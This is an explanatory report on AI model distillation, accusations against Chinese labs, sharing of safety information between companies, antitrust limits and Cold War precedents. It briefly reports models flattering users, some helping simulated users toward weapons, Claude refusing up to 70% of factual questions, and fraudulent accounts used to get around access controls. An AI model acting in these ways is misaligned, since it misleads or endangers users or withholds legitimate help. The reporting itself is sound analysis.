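Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view on safety. He argues that outside researchers can audit an open model, find its weaknesses and build defences, and that a world relying on a single dominant model would be fragile. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

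Amodei and Huang are probably both right about different dangers. Researchers can study an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, but so can people who want to misuse it. The competitive case for keeping Chinese models out, though, is weaker than it looks. Moonshot publishes its weights whether or not Americans use them, so a restriction would mainly stop American researchers and companies from learning what a Chinese rival has made public.

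### How a student model learns from a teacher

A company that keeps its weights secret still has to show customers its model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers to many questions, then trains a "student" model to produce similar ones.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing one. During distillation, the student reads part of the teacher's answer and assigns its own probabilities to the next word. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the teacher used. The penalty is about 2.3 if the student gave that word a 10% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over many millions of words, until the student tends to continue a text as the teacher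 would. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning steps, the student learns to work through problems in a similar way.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a richer version in 2015, in which the student is trained on all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher assigns a photograph 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and 1% for "car", the student learns that the picture shows a dog and that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Anyone who has a model's weights can obtain all these probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually see only the chosen words, so a student trained on them learns less from each example and needs more examples.

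A teacher can also grade several answers that the student writes to the same question, and training then makes the higher-graded answers more likely. The student learns from the grades rather than the teacher's wording, and it can come to solve problems in ways the teacher never showed it.

Distillation does not give the developer the teacher's weights, original data, training code or failed experiments. The student has its own weights and often a different architecture. The developer still needs an already capable student model and the computing power to train it. Distillation also leaves out most of the safeguards, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its trainers include refusals in the examples.

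Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI and Microsoft first accused DeepSeek shortly after it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a congressional committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that it knew employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News.

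Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) raised the number of laboratories to seven and reported a far larger volume of exchanges.

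| Developer | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
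| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which company did the most. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes an earlier letter to American lawmakers, sent in June, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so its total partly overlaps with the later figure.

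The evidence that particular laboratories were responsible comes mostly from Anthropic's own records. In February, Anthropic said that technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

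The account is detailed, and the companies' agreement makes it more credible. Outsiders still can't check most of it, since Anthropic would have to publish customer records and reveal how it identifies suspicious accounts. Even to accuse a rival of taking secrets, a company has to decide which secrets to disclose as proof. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports chip export controls. In the February statement, it argued that Chinese progress looks like evidence against those controls only to people who don't know about distillation.

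The American government endorsed the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

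Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use and adapt. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's requests went mostly to its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one Zhipu abandoned.

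Several companies have independently made the general charge, and these problems don't undermine it. They are a reason to be careful with claims that a particular American model went into a particular Chinese one. Showing that a laboratory collected a model's answers is much easier than showing how much those answers improved its product.

### China's reply and the legal question

China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique and a common way for models to learn from each other. The ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It also accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

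That last point is only partly fair. Chinese developers that publish weights generally invite others to build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But American developers also trained on vast numbers of other people's books and websites without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Lichtenberg (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long argument about where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

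The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms, and Anthropic's forbid using Claude's answers to train a competitor and using Claude from China. The ministry objects to the terms themselves. In the fuller Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson said some American companies were abusing their market position by imposing broad regional restrictions, and used a Chinese expression for unfair terms that a stronger party dictates.

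A contract also binds only those who accept it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime may never have agreed to any terms with Anthropic covering those transcripts, in which case Anthropic would need a legal claim other than breach of contract.

The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. It is much less clear whether it is trade-secret theft, because a company can hardly call a model's answer secret after showing it to a customer, and reverse engineering is lawful. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive. Copyright offers little help, because American law generally requires a human author.

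The accusers have two better arguments. First, American law counts misrepresentation as an improper way of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation. Second, in a 2020 dispute between sellers of insurance quotations, a federal appeals court held that copying a huge number of quotations with an automated program could be misappropriation, even though the public could look up each one. A court might treat copying millions of Claude's answers the same way.

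Their other argument concerns the model's reasoning. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and hides the full text, which looks very much like a reasonable measure to protect a secret. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek still obtained some of the hidden text. Of everything distillers have taken, this text probably comes closest to the legal definition of a trade secret.

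Winning in court might change little. Uren expects American countermeasures to have limited effect, because students, professors and programmers in China also pay for unauthorised access to American models, and records of their conversations can end up as training data. The US government has stronger tools but has hesitated to use them. In June 2026 it was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Meanwhile, American developers have agreed to share information about distillation with one another.

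### Secrets that reached Anthropic

Distillation also sent secrets in the other direction. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but the text of those requests went to an American company.

An employee of a Chinese technology company gave internal documents to what appeared to be DeepSeek, including the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords. Another user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

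No government would have agreed to such an exchange. If Anthropic's account is accurate, laboratories rushing to catch up gave an American rival more sensitive information about Chinese organisations than any proposal for cooperation would require.

### Does a small gap show copying?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December 2026, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

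The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It grew by 29 days because 29 days passed without a better open model, so the figure depends on when it is measured. At their release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

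The true gap is probably larger. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Public tests may also understate the gap, since developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models roughly 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions.

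Kimi K3.1 Pro's results vary in this way. Moonshot reports that the model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a well-known test of programming agents. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

According to ASIS International, an April 2026 White House memo argued that distilled models can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Kimi's uneven results are consistent with that, but a laboratory that worked alone and concentrated on popular tests would produce the same pattern.

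A laboratory that is behind has honest ways to catch up. It can read published research, and once a rival has achieved a result, it need not spend money finding out whether that result is possible. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method when it introduced the model in September 2024, but its rivals knew it had used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with a paper describing its method in detail. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. American laboratories could in turn learn from DeepSeek's paper.

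The same model can also be the product of both independent discovery and copying. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. DeepSeek has said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which its own model may have absorbed by accident. Every developer that trains on recent web pages now absorbs some answers written by other developers' models.

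Settling how much distillation contributed would require a laboratory to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories collected, so distillation probably helped those laboratories considerably. But the finding doesn't show how many of the 93 days they would otherwise have needed.

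### The theft of Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents from the company's network to a personal account in May 2022, and eventually took more than 2,000 pages. They described the specialised chips Google uses to train its models, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one machine. During this time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Google found the earlier uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

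At his trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because Google had let thousands of employees open them, and so had not taken the "reasonable measures" the law requires to keep them secret. The jury rejected this argument and in January 2026 convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries a sentence of up to 15 years.

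Prosecutors did not have to prove that a Chinese company had built anything from the files, and proving it would have been difficult. A supercomputer design is useful to an organisation that can manufacture the chips, write the remaining software and employ people who understand both. Distillation requires far less of a thief, which may be why it has become the larger problem. The case also shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. Ding copied files for about a year at a company with a large security department, and the uploads remained undiscovered for months afterwards.

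### What engineers take with them

Most knowledge that moves between American laboratories is probably carried in the memories of employees who change jobs. California, where most of the laboratories have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. Its courts also refuse to block a move just because the new job would make disclosure hard to avoid. An engineer may not take files or reveal trade secrets, but may use general skill and experience. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because someone who spent six months on an approach that failed will not suggest it to a new employer, and a court could not tell this apart from good judgement.

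xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to draw that boundary in September 2025, when it sued OpenAI in federal court in California. It alleged that OpenAI had hired away its staff to obtain trade secrets, including source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint and gave xAI permission to amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by departing employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets, or that they had used any in their new jobs.

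The ruling shows a general problem for companies in xAI's position. A company can search its own records to find out what a departing engineer copied, but the competitor holds the evidence of what happened next. The company must allege enough about the competitor's conduct before a court will let it examine that evidence.

Fewer engineers move between American and Chinese laboratories than between two companies in San Francisco, and distance, visas and security checks slow such moves. Engineers who change jobs therefore spread methods more among American companies than to China.

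### Which secrets leak and which have held

The abilities of a released model reach rivals fastest. A competitor can test the model within hours of its release and begin collecting its answers the same day, as MiniMax did. Similar abilities appear in an open-weight model a few months later, through distillation, independent work or both. Companies can slow this by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious requests, but they can't stop it while they sell access to the public.

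Unreleased models have been much better protected from copying. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil its Mythos models, which it offers only to selected organisations. Limiting access costs a company revenue, and the protection ends when the model goes on general release. An international test of an unreleased model would therefore expose something competitors currently find hard to get.

The weights of leading closed models also appear not to have been stolen or leaked. None of the accusations against Chinese laboratories is about stealing weights, and laboratories that had the weights would not have needed to collect 151 million answers. Weights are much less safe once many outside recipients have copies than while only a few people in one company handle them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody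 had posted them online.

Data and training environments are harder to classify, because distillers can rebuild some of a leading laboratory's collection, though no public evidence suggests that a rival has copied one wholesale. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, supply solutions and grade the results. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a competitor cannot download or buy in the same form.

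Training methods spread at very different speeds. A general idea, such as using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, spreads as soon as someone publishes it or shows that it works. The detailed settings, fixes and failed experiments stay inside a company until engineers leave, and even then only parts of them get out. A developer needs these details to produce the next model. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If Chinese laboratories had learned everything from the answers of American models, including how to improve on them, they would have had a good chance of taking the lead by now.

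Inspectors who saw a company's records of training methods and failed experiments would have information that distillation cannot recover and that rivals have so far obtained only in part. These leaks therefore don't show that companies would lose little by admitting inspectors, as some people infer, though that may be true if the inspectors see only what a released model can do.

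## When have competing AI companies shared sensitive information?

Competing AI companies regularly warn each other about misuse of their models, and a few have let a rival use a model for testing or security work. In nearly all of these exchanges the companies kept their weights and training methods private, and no Chinese developer took part.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. At first the Forum passed on warnings case by case. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

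In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information among themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack

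Over the next year, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used the arrangement to develop test datasets and guidance for questions about biology and hacking that could be asked for harmless or harmful purposes.

Jailbreaks are easy to share because the recipient can test one on its own model the same day and fix any weakness it finds, while learning almost nothing about how the other company trains its models. A warning about a capability is more sensitive because it reveals to competitors what a model can do, perhaps before the model's release.

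Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. They may train a model on data they create from that information, but only to fix a known safety gap. A company can't easily check whether a rival has followed these rules, so it probably shares only information whose misuse it could tolerate. Since the agreement is voluntary, it can also withhold anything it likes.

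Outsiders know little about how the exchange works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) noted that few details were public, and the Forum's later documents do not include how many warnings members have sent or who sent them. The Forum's claim that the exchange has led to concrete improvements in security is plausible, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

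### Three rivals against Chinese competitors

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum to help each other detect suspected distillation by Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum had already described the main techniques in a public guide, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), dated the same day in February as Anthropic's first accusations.

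Sharing helps because a distiller can spread its requests over several American companies, each of which sees only part of the campaign. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a list of signs that companies could usefully compare, including account details, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, drew up the list.

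A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same prompt always produces the same hash, so two companies can compare hashes to discover that they have received identical prompts without showing each other the words. A distiller can evade this method by changing one word, which produces a different hash.

A competitor could not build a better model from these signs of misuse, but they do reveal something about a company's customers and about how it recognises a suspicious account, which distillers would want to know.

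The three companies were cooperating against other competitors, which is much easier than cooperating with those competitors. Distillation threatens all three, and countering it doesn't require any of them to slow down or give up a customer it wants to keep. Their success is little evidence that they could work with DeepSeek or Moonshot, and it may have made working with them harder. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported that Chinese state media took the news as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

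According to Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillers and had not yet talked about ways to stop them. He blamed antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published their findings that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

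Each company sent requests to the other's models over the internet, as a customer would. Each also relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside its own models, because these would have blocked the tests. Neither company received the other's weights or learned its training methods.

The results showed weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

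Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons, or plan terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

A competitor's tests may find a fault that a company missed because it never thought to test for it. The competitor also has a reason to look hard for faults, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been.

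All the tested models were already public, which made the exchange much less risky. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies tested only public models because they feared regulators would object to tests of unreleased ones. A commercial reason seems at least as likely. OpenAI was only weeks from launching GPT-5 and had little to gain from letting its closest competitor try it first.

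The companies were also quarrelling over access at the time. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. It promised to keep access open for safety tests and performance comparisons. The companies could evidently separate testing from their commercial dispute, which is encouraging. But both called the exercise a pilot, and when Felstead surveyed such collaborations in March 2026, he described no other mutual test.

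### Access to Mythos under Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let the organisations fix their own systems before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models.

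Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that OpenAI had a similar programme for trusted security specialists. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

Glasswing gave the partners access to Mythos but not its weights, so Anthropic can log and limit their requests, add a safeguard overnight or close an account. It would lose all this control over any partner that had its own copy of the weights.

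With access to Mythos, Google's engineers could still see how well it handled real security work, which is useful to a company building a competing model. In principle they could also have collected its answers for distillation. Limiting access to trusted partners reduces the risk of distillation, and Just Security counts this among the advantages of the restricted release.

Competitors do obtain more than access when they pay enough. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Its rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's, but it had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and owned about 27% of it. Unlike Google or a Chinese laboratory,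 it therefore gained when OpenAI did well.

### Discoveries about cryptography

By late 2026, the two companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses. According to *The New York Times*, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

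On 5 December the companies answered in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies agreed on a public position and on how to handle dangerous results. They may not have shown each other the results, and the government may be the only party that has seen both companies' findings. Restricting the findings made sense because anyone who understands such a weakness might be able to exploit it until banks, governments and software companies have replaced the affected systems.

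*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) is a response by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

Her argument is especially strong for mathematics. If a company keeps its model weights secret, a rival still has to train its own model, but others can find a mathematical weakness on their own. The best open-weight models are only months behind the models that the two companies sell. Secrecy can therefore give defenders time to repair the affected systems, but probably not much. A long pause in American research could even leave the defenders knowing less than an attacker elsewhere.

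### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

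Warning a competitor about a jailbreak or a stolen password, or agreeing on a test of AI models' hacking ability, is usually defensible because it does not affect what either company sells or how much it charges. Exchanging prices, costs or release plans is risky, even at a meeting about safety, because each company could use the information to compete less hard. For example, a company that knows its rival will release nothing until March has less reason to hurry its own release.

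An agreed slowdown is the riskiest of all, because it looks like a limit on output. Much depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which laboratories stop work on a type of model after a dangerous test result:

| Version | Why a laboratory pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
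| Voluntary | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | It has promised the other laboratories | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | It has promised an auditor who tests everyone's models | Uncertain, though objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | The government orders it | None |

An agreement to limit competition can violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous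 would be making a very similar argument.

The Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations, so a pact between OpenAI and DeepSeek would probably raise the same questions. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it could be unlawful once the two sides agreed on terms.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, alleging that the leaders had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

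Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite the July statement by AI employees as an early sign of the alleged agreement. Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of a contract, and the companies may well win. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, and company lawyers have probably noticed that such weak evidence was enough to start one.

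### Proposals for reform

The simplest reform is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, to explain what cooperation they allow between competitors. They had general guidelines on this from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them. The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, acknowledging that the withdrawal left companies without guidance.

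A company can also ask the Justice Department for an opinion on a particular plan. The department restarted these "business review letters" in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). The reviews have often taken months, which is too slow for researchers who find a dangerous flaw and want to call a competitor the same day.

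Neither kind of guidance would prevent customers or state governments from suing. State attorneys general have also opposed simple rules that would declare some information exchanges safe in advance, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. They want to examine each arrangement as a whole.

Congress could give stronger protection to companies that share information. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies share information and help each other deal with listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model, as long as they told the Justice Department first.

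To prevent abuse, the bill would require companies to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients would need internal controls to keep the information from being used for other purposes. The exemption for sharing would not cover price or cost information, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the dangers worse.

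The rules on delays are looser. Companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval. The notice would be secret, so customers might never learn that several companies had agreed to hold back a model. Secrecy is sensible when the notice describes a dangerous flaw, but the bill would keep every notice entirely secret.

The part of the AI proposal on sharing has a good precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from exchanging information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and the following year Congress passed an exemption. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the AI proposal argues that the exemption barely changed the law's limits but made them much clearer.

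Felstead suggests another route, through a law that already protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and a company that loses may owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. The act doesn't protect agreements to limit output, but Congress could add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that follow a specific danger.

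The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a panel of unnamed experts preferred agency guidance to antitrust exemptions. One warned of the "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, so readers might have expected its panel to be more supportive of the companies' request.

### Is antitrust an obstacle or an excuse?

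FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

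The companies have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 and tested each other's models without an exemption, which gives the sceptics some support. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, days after Amodei's essay, Lehane said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, but *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the practising lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

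But the companies' lawyers seem genuinely worried about antitrust law, though they may be too cautious. Anthropic was asking for clearer antitrust rules in 2024, long before it called for a slowdown. Meserole's testimony is also hard to dismiss as an excuse. American companies badly want to stop distillation and would gain commercially by discussing how to do it, yet the Forum's members avoided the subject.

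Some useful plans require companies to reach an agreement. Suppose three American companies have equally capable new models and want to delay distillation by offering them only to trusted partners at first. If one company releases its model to everyone, Chinese laboratories can train on its outputs, and the other two have lost sales for nothing. A company that wants to give the government 90 days to test a model instead of 30 has the same problem if its competitors do not wait. In both cases the companies would have to promise each other to hold back, which is legally risky under the Sherman Act.

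Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to an agreed slowdown, at least until a government orders one or Congress passes an exemption. But it is a poor reason to withhold test methods, accident reports or ways of containing a model, and it does not explain why companies keep their training methods from each other. Competitors can legally do research together, and the law on joint research reduces the damages they risk. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably find a lawful way to pool much of what they know about training safer models, but each would be giving its closest rival something valuable.

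## What did the United States and the Soviet Union reveal to each other?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many missiles they had, where they kept them and how powerful certain test explosions had been, but not how to build better weapons. These exchanges show that rivals can work together on a dangerous technology, and supporters of cooperation on AI often cite them for this reason, as Bucknall and colleagues do. But the two countries shared only a narrow range of information, and they spent years deciding how to keep it narrow.

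### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In early PALs, a switch in the weapon's arming circuit stayed open, blocking the current, until someone entered the correct digits.

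American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one ordered by Moscow. They therefore talked openly about PALs. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962.

Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States gave the Soviet Union "basic designs". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose history of the case they cite, writes that the Americans shared only the general concept. Ding's account is more plausible, since Soviet engineers had to fit any lock to Soviet weapons and would have had little use for an American circuit diagram. The United States kept the codes and the details of the circuits secret, because someone who knew them might have been able to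 bypass the lock.

The concept was safe to explain because it has nothing to do with how a bomb explodes. A Soviet engineer could learn that a coded switch should interrupt the arming circuit without learning the shape of the plutonium or how the surrounding explosives compressed it.

Later PALs were harder to share. Engineers built them deeper into the weapon so that a thief could not easily bypass them, and explaining them fully would have revealed more about the weapon. The United States did not share the technology with China or Pakistan when the question arose decades later. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact between the countries' experts. American officials also feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall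 risk.

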